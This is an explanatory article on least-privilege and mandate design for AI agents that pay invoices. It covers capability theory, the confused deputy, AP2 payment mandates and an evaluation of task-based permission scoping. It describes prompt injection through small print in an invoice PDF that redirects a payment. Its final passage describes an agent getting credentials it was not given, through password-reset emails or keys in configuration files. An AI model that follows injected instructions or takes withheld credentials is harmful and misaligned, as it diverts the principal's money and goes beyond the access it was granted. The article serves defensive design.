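# Least-privilege design for AI agents that handle money

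## Least authority and what a financial agent holds

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. A user states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent searches, sends messages, edits files, places orders or pays bills to reach it. Least-privilege design gives the agent only the power over money that its current task requires, and only until the task ends. Systems outside the agent enforce those limits and withdraw the power. Most of the underlying ideas date from the 1960s and 1970s, when computer scientists had to stop users of shared machines from damaging one another's work. Agents are a new setting for these ideas because an agent's next action depends on text it has just read, some of which strangers may have written.

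The *principal* is the person or organisation that owns the money and for whom the agent acts. A *credential* is anything that makes a payment system accept an instruction, such as a password, a token (a string that software presents in place of a password), a card number or a signing key. The *verifier* is the system that checks the agent's request against what the principal has allowed, and accepts or refuses it. It may belong to the bank, a card network or the principal. These terms are used differently across the literature, especially "principal". *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, the 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder that gave the field much of its vocabulary, uses the word for any entity in a computer system that can receive authorisations. Microsoft uses that broader sense in its security guidance of July 2026, which advises firms to treat every agent as a principal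 with its own identity, a named owner and a stated purpose.

A valid credential shows that somebody has the right secret, but not that the principal wanted this particular payment. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) examine this gap in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources. They argue that a system should make a new authorization decision each time an agent calls outside software, checking whose authority the agent is using, for which task and within what limits. In older payment software the gap was usually small because a person pressed the button. An agent can go through several planning steps, use many retrieved documents and perhaps involve helper agents between the person's request and the payment.

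Suppose a small firm has €60,000 in its current account and wants an agent to pay three approved invoices, for €1,200, €900 and €2,100, by 17:00 on Friday. The quickest way is to give the agent the account password, which banks commonly forbid, and the means to pass any second check the bank makes. This would expose the whole balance, although the payments total only €4,200, or 7% of it. A daily transfer limit might slow any loss, but the whole balance would still be within the agent's reach.

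A password given to an agent to pay invoices still works after the invoices are paid. Access that stays valid when no task needs it is called *standing access*, and it tends to accumulate through neglect. Microsoft describes teams that grant broad administrator rights to get a pilot running and never narrow them, and it warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice.

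### The least-privilege rule

In a 1974 paper on Multics, an early time-sharing operating system, Jerome Saltzer wrote that every program and every privileged user should operate with "the least amount of privilege necessary to complete the job". He argued that limiting privilege leaves fewer ways for privileged programs to interact badly, reduces the damage from accidents, and gives investigators fewer programs to audit when somebody misuses a privilege. He compared the rule to the military's "need to know".

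In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder extended least privilege to every user, privileged or not. It became one of the eight design principles that *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* revisits. Two of the others also matter for payments. Fail-safe defaults means the system refuses a request unless something explicitly allows it. Complete mediation means the system checks every request, rather than checking once at login and trusting whatever follows.

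The audit argument also applies to the firm with three invoices. Suppose €5,000 goes missing in March. If the agent, the bookkeeper and an accounting package all use the same password, any of them could have sent the money, and the bank's records will show only that the customer logged in. If the agent's credential could not have paid out more than €4,200 in total, or paid anyone except three suppliers, the firm can quickly rule the agent out.

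### Permission and authority

The rule leaves open what counts as "privilege". In *Paradigm Regained*, a 2003 paper on access control, Miller and Shapiro point out that it could mean least *permission* or least *authority*, and that the two differ enormously. Miller's 2006 doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition*, defines both. A program's permissions determine what it may do directly to the things it can reach. Its authority covers every effect it can cause, directly or through other programs that will act on its requests.

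In Miller's illustration, Alice has permission to write to a password file and Bob does not. But Bob may talk to Alice, and Alice writes whatever he asks her to. Bob therefore has authority to write to the file, although a list of permissions would not show it.

An agent can easily have more authority over money than its permissions suggest. Suppose the firm gives its agent no access to the bank, only permission to add lines to a payments file, which the accounting package uploads to the bank every evening. If the package uploads whatever is in the file, the agent has authority over the whole €60,000. Someone who reviewed the agent's bank permissions would find none and might well approve it. Microsoft similarly warns that when an agent can reach email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository, each connection may look low-risk, but together they allow actions that nobody authorised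 as a whole.

Authority is harder to work out than permission because it depends on how programs behave as well as on how someone has connected them. One can assume the worst, namely that every program will do anything its permissions allow. Miller and Shapiro call this conservatively safe, and complain that it leaves out the programs whose purpose is to enforce security. Counting on the known behaviour of some programs gives a tighter bound. (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, later turned Miller's informal terms into formal definitions, using a small model programming language.)

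This suggests assuming the worst of a financial agent but relying on the verifier that checks its payments. Nobody can vouch for what a language model will do with every document it might read, whereas a verifier that compares a payee and an amount with a short list is a small program that people can inspect and test. On those assumptions, an agent with the password can lose €60,000. If every payment must pass a verifier that accepts only the three approved invoices, once each, and no other route to the account exists, the worst the agent can do is pay €4,200 to the right suppliers or fail to pay them.

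How much authority a program needs also depends on the form in which it receives its instructions. Miller and Shapiro compare two ways of making the same copy of a file on Unix. The command *cp* receives the names of two files as text and must open them itself. Since the user might have named any file, even the least authority *cp* can work with covers everything the user can read or write. The user can also have the shell (the program that interprets typed commands) open the two files and pass them to the command *cat*, which then needs access only to those two files.

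An agent given a password and a list of suppliers' names is like the Unix command *cp*, which is given file names and needs the user's authority to open the files. The agent needs power over the whole account because it has to turn the names into payments itself. If the firm's own software looks up the suppliers and gives the agent a credential that can pay only one fixed invoice, the agent can do the same job with far less authority. So an agent that seems to need broad access may need it only because of how somebody set up the task.

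### The confused deputy and prompt injection

A program can also cause harm while using only the authority it legitimately has. The standard account is Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare had a compiler that any customer could run. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in its home directory, and the operating system gave it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one customer who had learned the name of the billing file supplied it. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

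Hardy finds fault with each of the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write in its own directory, but some customers might have legitimate access there. It could refuse that one file name, but the directory held other sensitive files and would hold more. He traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and the licence from the company. The compiler had no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy's remedy is the *capability*, a reference that both identifies a thing and carries the right to use it. A customer who wants output in a file gives the compiler a capability for that file, which he can do only if he already has one.

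It is one anecdote, with details changed, but it is enough to show that someone can misuse the legitimate power of correct code without holding that power himself. The same can happen with payments. Suppose a firm's program lets suppliers update their bank details and can edit every supplier's record. A dishonest supplier sends an update with a competitor's supplier number and his own account number. The program has the power to make the change, so it does, and the next payment of €2,100 goes to the wrong company. The dishonest supplier never had access to his competitor's record or the firm's bank; he only had to give the competitor's number. If each supplier's request had carried a capability to that supplier's own record, he could not have referred to anyone else's.

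*Prompt injection* is an attack in which someone places instructions in text that a language model will read, so that the model follows them as if its user had given them. An invoice might arrive as a PDF with a line in small print saying that the supplier has changed banks and payment should go to a different account. Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which the agent follows untrusted content using the human user's authority. They recommend separately tracking who passed authority to whom and where each piece of content came from. Both matter for an email inbox, because the agent needs authorisation to open it and anyone with the address can send instructions to it.

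The comparison with Hardy's compiler is only partly apt. The compiler had no way to specify whose authority it was using, but would have done so correctly if it could. A language model reads the principal's request and the invoice's small print as one stream of text. If it believes a false claim in the small print that the supplier has changed banks, it will correctly state that it is paying on the firm's behalf, but name the attacker's account. A better way to declare intentions would not prevent this, because the intention came from the attacker.

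Noyan (2026) makes the same distinction in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*. Classical capability systems trust a program to hold its own credentials and to pass on narrower ones when it delegates. An agent built on a language model does not merit that trust, so software outside the agent has to decide what it may do. For the three invoices, this means fixing the suppliers' account numbers before the agent opens any PDFs. Instructing the agent to ignore changes of bank details may make the attack work less often, but Microsoft lists relying on such prompts instead of hard authorisation boundaries among the common mistakes.

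### What agents hold in practice

A principal can give an agent power over money in several forms, which differ considerably in what a thief or a confused agent could do with them. Terms vary between providers, so the entries below describe the usual case.

| Credential | What it allows | What misuse can do |
|---|---|---|
| Bank password, with the second check | Acting as the customer: viewing everything, paying anyone, adding payees | Empty the account, and use any overdraft |
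| Read-only data access | Fetching balances and past transactions | Move no money directly, but reveal whom the principal pays, how much and when |
| Card number and security details | Buying from merchants that accept the card | Spend up to the card's limit; the cardholder can dispute charges afterwards |
| Exchange key (for a trading platform) | Placing trades, and making withdrawals if the owner has switched them on | Withdraw the holdings, or lose them through bad trades |
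| Wallet signing key (for cryptocurrency) | Signing any transfer from the wallet | Take everything the key controls, usually with nobody able to reverse it |

An exchange key without withdrawal rights and read-only access both look safer than they are, because each gives more authority than permission, in Miller's sense. An attacker who controls the exchange key can't withdraw money, but he can extract it through a trade by using the key to buy a thinly traded asset from himself at an absurdly high price. Read-only access doesn't permit payments, but it shows an attacker which suppliers the firm pays and roughly how much, which is what he needs to write a convincing false invoice. He still has to fool someone else into paying it.

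All five normally outlast any single task. A card runs for years, and a wallet key has no expiry date at all.

Authorising a payment means accepting the instruction to make it. Settlement follows when the institutions involved transfer the money and the obligation ends. This can take seconds for an instant transfer or days for a card purchase, so revoking an agent's credential stops new instructions but may not stop payments that a verifier has already accepted.

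### Job roles and tasks

Very few organisations apply least privilege to their staff task by task. Most use role-based access control, which attaches permissions to a job and gives them to whoever does it. A firm's bookkeeper can therefore pay suppliers even on days when no invoice is due. Noyan attributes this to cost. Changing a person's access for each task requires a request, an approval and someone to make the change, then the same steps to undo it. Firms could accept this compromise partly because a bookkeeper who misused the access would risk their salary, their reputation and prosecution, and because one person can make only so many payments in an afternoon. These restraints mostly don't apply to an agent.

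Many firms have provisioned agents as they would employees, with a fixed set of credentials that covers anything the role might ever need. Microsoft describes how that set then grows. A team gives an agent a broad reading role because its first job only involves looking things up. Later the agent also has to fix the problems it finds, which requires write access, so the team grants broader access than it intended and moves on.

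Unlike a bookkeeper's task, an agent's task arrives as text that software can read when the work is assigned. Noyan argues that this removes the reason for settling on roles, since a program can now choose the permissions in a fraction of a second, where a person used to wait for a ticket. The methods for choosing them need their own scrutiny. His measurements give some idea of how much exposure roles leave in place. Compared with an agent that holds all fifteen permissions in his scheme, each weighted by its risk, limits by department removed 27.9% of the exposure, and adding a classifier that read each task raised the figure to 84.4%.

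These numbers come from one author's tests on 100 synthetic office tasks, none of them an attack, and the 84.4% includes some permissions that the tasks needed. The direction of the result seems right and is not very surprising, since a role has to cover every task in it. The size of the gap in a real finance department is unknown.

Relying on text also brings back the earlier problem, because an attacker may be able to influence the task description. Noyan concedes that his classifier will grant too much privilege if someone has poisoned the description. Microsoft takes a more conservative approach and advises keeping the agent's identity stable, designing its roles around small units of work, and adding privileges only for the duration of a workflow that needs them.

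Under either approach, somebody has to specify the task, and ordinary instructions omit a lot. "Pay this week's approved invoices" is enough for a bookkeeper, who knows which three invoices are meant and would call to check if a supplier's bank had changed. A verifier can only compare values, so it needs the three suppliers' account numbers, the amounts (€1,200, €900 and €2,100) and the deadline of 17:00 on Friday.

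## Writing the task mandate as limits a machine can check

A *task mandate* records what the principal allows an agent to do for one task, as limits that software can check. Account numbers, amounts and a deadline are most of what the firm needs for its three invoices, but not all. A payment mandate should set eight limits: the permitted action, the payee, the amount of each payment, the budget, the number of payments, the funding source, the time window, and whether the agent may delegate. Omitting any of them allows a particular kind of loss.

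### What each limit prevents

The permitted action matters because the other limits apply only to payments. A business account also lets its holder add payees, apply for credit and set up standing orders. If the mandate doesn't restrict the agent to single transfers, the agent could set up a standing order of €1,200 a month to the first supplier. The first payment would be within every other limit, but the bank would keep paying after the task ended.

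A limit on payees prevents diversion. Without one, the agent can stay within the amount limits and the deadline and still send all €4,200 to a stranger. The limit has to identify the payee's account, not just their name, or a fraudulent change of bank details would get past it.

The cap on each payment catches misread figures. Many European invoices show twelve hundred euros as "1.200,00", and a program that strips out the punctuation will read that as 120000. A €2,100 cap stops that payment. Without a cap, one mistake can use up the whole budget and leave the other suppliers unpaid.

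The *budget* is the most the agent may spend in total under one mandate. It prevents losses from building up through payments that each look reasonable. An agent with a cap but no budget can keep making €2,100 payments until the account is empty.

Limiting the number of payments stops duplicates, though it doesn't reduce the largest possible loss once there is a budget. Without that limit, an agent stuck in a loop could pay the €900 invoice four times, spending €3,600, and then have too little left for either of the other two invoices.

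Naming the funding source in the mandate keeps the agent from drawing on the firm's other accounts. Without that limit, the agent might pay the right suppliers the right amounts from the payroll account, and the firm would find out only when wage payments failed. It might also charge a credit card and run up interest.

The time window prevents late payments that are no longer wanted. Suppose the agent fails to pay the invoices on Friday, the bookkeeper pays them by hand on Monday, and the agent retries on Tuesday. Without an end time, the retry succeeds and the firm pays twice. A start time is less important, but it can stop an agent from paying before the goods arrive.

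If the mandate doesn't restrict delegation, three helper agents could each get a copy and track their spending separately, allowing them to spend €12,600 in total on a €4,200 budget. A ban on delegation prevents that, but it limits the helpers' permissions more than their authority, in Miller's sense, because a helper that can't pay anyone may still supply the account number that the agent pays.

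### How much the agent can lose

Let *B* be the money the agent can draw on, *T* the budget, *c* the cap on each payment and *n* the number of payments allowed. Each payment is at most *c* and there are at most *n* of them, so the total cannot exceed *c* × *n*. It cannot exceed the budget either, or the money available. Therefore

loss ≤ min(*B*, *T*, *c* × *n*).

If the only limit is a cap of €2,100 per payment, the agent can empty the firm's €60,000 account by making 28 payments of €2,100 and one of €1,200. Also limiting it to three payments reduces the most it can spend to €6,300, which is still 50% more than the €4,200 the firm owes. A total budget of €4,200 removes the excess.

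| Limits in force | Most that can leave the account | Most that can go where the firm does not owe it |
|---|---|---|
| €2,100 cap | €60,000 | €60,000 |
| €2,100 cap, three payments | €6,300 | €6,300 |
| €2,100 cap, three payments, €4,200 budget | €4,200 | €4,200 |
| The same, and only the three suppliers as payees | €4,200 | €3,300 |
| One payee and one exact amount for each invoice, once each | €4,200 | €0 |

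Even though every payee is a genuine supplier, the agent could overpay by €3,300 if it made two payments of €2,100 to the supplier that is owed €900. The firm would probably get the money back after some correspondence, but the other two invoices would be overdue in the meantime. Tying each amount to its payee prevents this.

The bound holds only if the verifier checks every limit, counts correctly and controls the only route to the money. If the verifier ignores the budget, *T* drops out of the formula. An overdraft increases *B*. Bounds also add up across mandates, so a firm that issues such a mandate every week and never closes any has €16,800 exposed after four weeks if the agent has paid nothing.

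### Roles and mandates in AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is the most detailed public attempt at a common format for such mandates. Google announced it in September 2025 and in April 2026 donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. According to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*, the association's payments working group will also draw on a Mastercard framework, so the final standard may differ from the current version, v0.2.

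The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has five roles:

- The **Shopping Agent** finds products, assembles the order and carries out the purchase.
- The **Merchant** supplies the order and checks that the agent may buy those items.
- The **Credential Provider**, for example a digital wallet, checks that the agent may use the principal's card or account and supplies a credential for the purchase.
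- The **Merchant Payment Processor** handles the payment for the merchant and checks that the credential is for this order.
- The **Trusted Surface** is a screen on which the user reads and approves a mandate.

The Shopping Agent normally uses a language model, but the Trusted Surface must not use one. The other three roles may, but every check must run in deterministic code, meaning software that applies fixed rules. One company may play several or all five roles, which is convenient for the company but means the user has to trust it alone for every check.

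A purchase involves two kinds of mandate. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the merchant verifies it. A Payment Mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and from which card or account. The Credential Provider, the payment processor and the card network, if there is one, verify it. The merchant therefore doesn't need to see the user's full payment limits, and the wallet doesn't need to see the shopping list.

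Each kind of mandate can be open or closed. An *open mandate* sets limits for a purchase that nobody has chosen yet, and a *closed mandate* authorises one exact purchase. In the specification, the agent signs a separate closed mandate under the open one, which continues to exist. A verifier receives both and can compare what the agent wants to do with what the user approved. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, simplifies this slightly when he describes mandates as starting open and becoming closed when the order is final.

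### Buying while the user is absent

A user who is present can look at the final order and approve the closed mandates directly. When the user is away, the agent has to sign them with its private key. The open mandate, which the user has signed, contains the matching public key, so the verifier can check that the signature came from the agent the user authorized. A thief who copies the open mandate can't use it without the private key.

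The protocol also uses *hashes*. A hash is a short string that software computes from a document, and any change to the document changes the hash. Including an order's hash in a mandate ties the mandate to that order. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes the flow roughly as follows.

1. The user gives the agent a shopping task, and the agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate.
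2. The Trusted Surface displays the drafts. The user confirms their identity, for example with a fingerprint, and approves them.
3. The Trusted Surface signs both mandates with the user's key. Each contains the agent's public key, and the Payment Mandate contains a hash of the open Checkout Mandate. The user can now leave.
4. The agent assembles an order with a merchant. The merchant signs the order and asks for a mandate.
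5. The agent selects the open mandates that apply, writes a closed version of each, and signs both with its private key. Both closed mandates contain the hash of the merchant's signed order.
6. The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the Credential Provider, which checks them and returns a payment token.
7. The agent sends the token and the open and closed Checkout Mandates to the merchant. The merchant compares them with the current order and the user's limits, then requests payment.
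8. The payment processor checks that the Payment Mandates belong to this order.
9. The processor issues a signed receipt for the payment, and the merchant issues one for the order.

A verifier must refuse if it doesn't recognise a limit, following Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. The merchant or Credential Provider can also report that it couldn't resolve one of the limits and bring the user back to approve the final order personally.

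An open mandate authorizes one purchase unless it provides for repeats. After presenting a mandate, the agent may not present another until it has a receipt showing that the first attempt failed. This rule works only if the agent follows it, and the agent is the party one would least like to depend on, so verifiers need their own record of what they have accepted.

### How verifiers evaluate the constraints

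In AP2, a limit in an open mandate is called a *constraint*. The Checkout Mandate has two. One requires the merchant handling the order to be on a list of merchants the agent may buy from. The other, called line items, works like a shopping list in which each entry has a quantity and a set of acceptable products.

In AP2's example, the user wants one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks. An order for red shoes and socks passes, but an order for both pairs of shoes or for red shoes alone fails. The merchant has to match every product in the order to an entry on the user's list, using each entry only once.

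This is harder when some products fit more than one entry. Suppose the first entry accepts red or blue shoes, the second accepts only red, and the order contains one pair of each. A program that assigns the red shoes to the first entry will have only the blue pair left for the second, and will wrongly refuse the order. The documentation suggests a standard mathematical method, *maximum flow*, which finds the largest quantity of products that can be matched to entries. The order passes if that quantity equals both the total on the list and the total in the order. If it is less than the list's total, something is missing, and if it is less than the order's total, the agent has added something.

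Line items don't include prices, so a merchant could sign an order for the right shoes at $900 and it would still satisfy the Checkout Mandate. Only the Payment Mandate can stop that purchase, which is a reason never to issue a Checkout Mandate alone.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* page defines the constraints on money. The payee in the closed mandate must be on the list of allowed payees. A similar list of cards and accounts lets the user fix the funding source. The payment must also be in a set currency, at or below a maximum and, optionally, at or above a minimum. These limits apply to the full transaction amount, so if the maximum is $100, a $99 pair of shoes with $8 delivery will fail.

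To check the budget, the verifier adds the requested amount to everything it has already approved under the same open mandate. It accepts the request if the sum is no more than the maximum, then stores the new total. The budget covers the whole life of the mandate, not each month. One sample constraint on the page allows a payment every month, up to twelve times, and another sets a budget of $1,000. A user who combined them might expect to spend about $83 a month, but the agent could spend the entire $1,000 in the first month unless an amount range prevented it.

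The recurrence constraint permits repeat payments. It sets a frequency, from daily to annual or on demand, and optionally a maximum number of payments. The verifier checks that enough time has passed since the last payment and that the maximum is "greater than or equal to the current occurrences". It is unclear from the wording whether the payment under review counts as an occurrence. If it doesn't, a maximum of three will allow a fourth payment, because only three have occurred when the agent requests it. Whoever builds the verifier should include the new payment in the count and test this case.

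The execution date has to fall between an earliest and a latest time, either of which the user may leave out. A closed mandate may also omit the execution date, which means that the payment should happen immediately. A verifier that skips the check when the date is missing might approve the payment a week late. FARIGATE, a product that verifies AP2 mandates, treats a missing date as the date of the decision and checks that date against the limits. Its makers describe this as stricter than the protocol's own software library, which suggests that the library skips the check.

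A more serious limitation, according to the same notes, is that FARIGATE records the budget and recurrence constraints but does not yet enforce them, because enforcement requires it to remember earlier payments. For a mandate with a €2,100 cap, three payments and a €4,200 budget, the number of payments and the budget both drop out of the formula, and the bound returns to the €60,000 balance. The principal therefore has to check which of the mandate's limits the verifier enforces.

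### The mandate for the three invoices

AP2 does not fit the invoices perfectly. Its flow starts from an order that the merchant has signed, but the three suppliers have only sent PDFs. Its payee entry has an identifier, a name and an optional website, but no bank account number. Because payees and amounts are separate constraints, one open mandate that lists three suppliers and a €2,100 maximum would still allow the €3,300 overpayment in the table above.

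The firm could avoid the last problem by issuing three open mandates, each with one payee and one exact amount. This works because an open mandate may contain any field of the closed one, and the closed mandate must then repeat the value unchanged. For suppliers who don't use the protocol, the firm can write the same limits in its own format and have its bank or its own payment software verify them. The full mandate might look like this, with sample account numbers and a deadline on Friday 9 October 2026.

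| Limit | Value |
|---|---|
| Principal | The firm |
| Agent | The invoice agent, identified by its public key |
| Permitted action | Single euro bank transfers; nothing else |
| Payees and amounts | As listed for each invoice below |
| Budget | 420000 euro cents, including any bank fees |
| Number of payments | 3, one for each invoice |
| Funding source | The firm's current account, without the overdraft |
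| Time window | From 7 October 2026, 07:00 UTC, to 9 October 2026, 15:00 UTC |
| Delegation | None |
| Any other request | Refuse |

| Invoice | Payee's account | Exact amount in euro cents | Times payable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-1187 | DE89 3704 0044 0532 0130 00 | 120000 | 1 |
| B-352 | NL91 ABNA 0417 1643 00 | 90000 | 1 |
| C-2041 | BE68 5390 0754 7034 | 210000 | 1 |

Exact amounts also prevent underpayment. If the mandate set only a maximum, the agent could pay €1 towards the first invoice and use up its one permitted payment.

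The budget and the number of payments are worth keeping as a check on mistakes in the mandate, even though three fixed payments can't total more than €4,200. If someone types an extra zero in the last row, the amounts no longer add up to the budget, and software can detect this before anyone signs. If nobody notices the error, the budget still blocks the €21,000 payment.

The mandate doesn't establish whether the firm should pay an invoice. If the third supplier never delivered the goods, or a fraudster's account number was already in the firm's records, the verifier will still approve a payment that is within the mandate's limits, and the firm will lose the money.

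Many tasks don't allow the firm to set an exact amount in advance. An electricity bill varies, so the firm might fix the supplier's account, allow one payment of €80 to €160 a month for twelve months, and set a total budget of €1,400. Without that budget, twelve payments at the €160 cap would total €1,920. The budget reduces the most the agent could spend by €520, but in a cold winter it may run out before the year ends. The firm has to decide how often it is willing to approve more.

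### Errors in writing a mandate

Units cause some of the worst errors because a number in the wrong unit still looks plausible. AP2 defines the amount range in whole minor units, which are cents for dollars, so $100.50 should be written as 10050, but the example beside the definition gives a maximum of 100.50. The longer sample mandate on the same page is correct, with 20000 for a $200 limit and 19900 for a $199 purchase. The mistake was still in AP2's documentation on 25 August 2026.

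Someone who copies the short example and writes 100 for a hundred dollars has set a limit of one dollar. This mistake is inconvenient but safe, since the verifier will refuse anything above that. A mistake in the budget can be dangerous, because the specification calls the maximum a "number" without giving a unit, and uses 1000.00 in its example. If the firm writes 420000, meaning cents, and the verifier interprets it as euros, the budget becomes €420,000. That is seven times what the firm has in its account, so the budget doesn't limit the firm's spending.

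It is sensible to put the unit in the field's name, as in "budget_cents", and to test the verifier with a payment one cent over each limit. FARIGATE warns that the encoded samples in the specification contain transcription errors, and advises developers to generate test data with the protocol's software library.

A deadline also needs a time zone. If the deadline is 17:00 on 9 October in Berlin or Paris, that is 15:00 UTC, and writing it as 17:00 UTC would give the agent two more hours.

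It is easy to leave out a limit on total spending, because people often give instructions one payment at a time. "Don't spend more than €2,100 on any invoice" doesn't limit the number of invoices, so an agent following it could spend the whole balance. The person writing the mandate should multiply the limit per payment by the maximum number of payments and check that the total is acceptable.

Vague wording is harder to fix, since it may express exactly what the user wants. One of AP2's examples is a request for two concert tickets, close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. A verifier can easily check the number of tickets, but the mandate has to specify whether the $1,000 limit is for each ticket or for both. A verifier can't check "close to the main stage" until somebody turns it into a list of acceptable seating areas. Another example is a request to buy shoes when the price falls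 below $100. A maximum of 10000 cents would also allow a price of exactly $100, so the correct limit is 9999 cents.

The word "approved" in the firm's original instruction, to pay this week's approved invoices, has the same problem. If the agent identifies approved invoices by looking for that word in emails, anyone who can email it can add an invoice to the list. The agent should take the list from the firm's accounting records.

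In AP2, the agent turns the user's words into a draft mandate, and the specification leaves open how it does so. The agent must repeat back what it understands the purchase to be, and the user must approve it. If the user approves a bad draft without reading it properly, the draft becomes a valid mandate and the verifier will enforce the wrong limits. For the three invoices, the approval screen should show the amounts in euros, the total, and each account number next to the one the firm used last time, with any difference marked. Few people would otherwise notice one changed digit in an eighteen-character account number.

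## Working out which permissions a task needs

The mandate for the three invoices lists payments, but the bank and the accounting package grant permissions, such as reading an invoice or creating a transfer. To turn the mandate into permissions, someone lists the actions the task requires, finds the operation that performs each action, and picks the narrowest permission that covers the operation. The agent usually still gets more access than it needs, because few systems offer a permission to read only those three invoices.

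If *N* is the set of permissions the task needs and *G* is the set the agent receives, *G* can be wrong in two ways. It can include permissions that are not in *N* (the excess) and omit permissions that are (the shortfall). Granting every permission removes the shortfall and granting none removes the excess, so a figure for one means little without the other.

### Permissions for the three invoices

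The agent needs permission to read three records in the accounting package so it can check that each invoice is still approved. It also needs permission to submit the three payments in the mandate and to read their status, so it can find out whether they went through. It doesn't need access to the suppliers' PDFs, because the mandate already fixes the account numbers and amounts.

Several other permissions look useful.

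| Permission | Why the agent might want it | Why the task works without it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the email inbox | Invoices arrive there | The accounting records list the approved ones, and anyone can send an email |
| Add or edit payees | A supplier may have changed banks | The mandate fixes the accounts, and a real change needs a new mandate |
| Read bank statements | To check that there is enough money | The bank refuses a payment it can't fund |
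| Move money between the firm's accounts | To cover a shortfall | The mandate names one funding source |
| Mark invoices as paid | To keep the books up to date | The bookkeeper can do it from the bank's records |

A bookkeeper would probably have all five, so an agent provisioned like a bookkeeper would get them too.

### Templates, rules and models

The simplest method is for a person to pick a template, such as "pay approved invoices", and fill in the invoice numbers. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) uses this method in its experiment. People review a list of permitted actions and resources for each task, and the model can't add to it. The method is slow for unfamiliar tasks, and a person in a hurry may choose the broadest template because it is the least likely to fail.

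Fixed rules can instead map each type of task to a set of permissions. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* recommends checking every tool call (a call the agent makes to a function in other software) against a written policy before it runs. Rules are predictable and easy to test. But a rule for "supplier payments" has to cover every supplier payment, so it can allow more than a particular payment needs. Job roles have the same weakness on a larger scale. Each task also still has to be classified before the right rule can be applied.

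In the third method, a model reads the task and proposes permissions, and fixed rules then narrow them. In *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which concerns coding agents, a model predicts what the task will need before the agent reads any project files or tool output. The host software validates the prediction and uses it to set the upper limit on permissions for the whole task, including any helper agents. The rules limit what a bad proposal can grant, but they can't restore a permission the model left out.

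A template is the obvious choice for invoices paid every week. The third method is more attractive when tasks vary too much for anyone to write templates in advance.

### An evaluation of task-based scoping

Noyan's September 2026 evaluation tests the third method. His system grants a permission only if three sources agree: a list of what the department may ever use, a classifier that reads the task description, and rules from company policy that forbid certain combinations. One rule stops most departments from combining database access with outgoing web requests.

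The data were 600 tasks at a fictional company with six departments. A language model labelled each task with the fewest permissions it needed, and an independent expert largely agreed with the labels. Noyan gave each of the fifteen permissions a weight of 3, 2 or 1 based on its risk, for a total of 31 units. He trained a small text classifier on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100.

| What limits the permissions | Weighted permissions removed | Tasks missing something they need |
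|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Department list | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Department list and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| Both, plus the policy rules | 84.4% | 23% |

The 84.4% is a share of all permissions, including those the tasks needed. The system removed a larger share of the excess. After filtering, an average task had about 4.85 of its original 31 units left, of which 0.53 were excess. It therefore needed at least 4.3 units, so at most 26.7 of the original units were excess. On those figures, the system removed around 98% of the excess, but it left nearly a quarter of the tasks without some of the permissions they needed.

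The department list added 0.2 percentage points to the classifier's result by taking permissions away from two tasks that needed them. The policy rules changed nothing, because the classifier never granted a forbidden combination. Noyan argues that a backstop should be judged with the other layers switched off. Without the classifier, the rules reduced the permissions of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. They did not reduce Finance's permissions, which stayed at 19 of the 31 units.

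Noyan also varied how confident the classifier had to be before it granted a permission, and compared the classifier with Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose language model given six worked examples.

| Classifier and setting | Excess left per task, in units | Tasks with everything they need |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier, strictest | 0.42 | 73% |
| Small classifier, recommended | 0.53 | 79% |
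| Small classifier, loosest | 0.97 | 84% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, middle setting | 1.12 | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, loosest | 2.88 | 90% |

In the last step, the excess more than doubles, but only one more task in a hundred gets everything it needs. No setting met both of the conditions Noyan had set before the experiment for a usable system: fewer than 10% of tasks left without a permission they need, and a precision of at least 0.90 (roughly, nine in ten of the permissions granted are needed).

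A single threshold is a crude way to make this trade-off when money is involved. Suppose the chance that a task needs a certain permission is *q*, and a wrongful refusal costs *R*. Withholding the permission then costs *qR* on average. Granting it costs *mL*, where *m* is the chance of misuse and *L* the resulting loss, so granting makes sense only if *qR* > *mL*. Take permission to add payees, where a refusal costs €20 of the bookkeeper's time and misuse has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing €60,000. Granting it costs €60 on average and withholding it costs at most €20, so the firm shouldn't grant it automatically even if the classifier is certain the task needs it. Permission to read a payment's status can do almost no damage, so the firm can grant it even when the classifier is unsure. Noyan's recommended setting is closer to this approach, since it requires a confidence of 0.8 for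 the riskiest permissions and 0.4 for the safest, but 0.8 would still let the agent add payees.

The test tasks came from the same six departments as the classifier's training data, and no agent carried out any of them. The results show how closely a classifier can reproduce a set of labels, but they don't measure how much theft or error it would prevent.

### Whether a withheld credential can be misused

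Noyan first argued in a workshop paper, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however cleverly it reasons. This is true of that credential for as long as the agent lacks it, but the principal cares about whether the agent can cause the same payment some other way.

An agent may be able to obtain a credential it was not given. Suppose a firm withholds the password to its payment service but lets the agent read email, and the service emails password-reset links. The agent can request a link, open the message and choose a new password. It can also obtain a key left in a configuration file if it can read that file.

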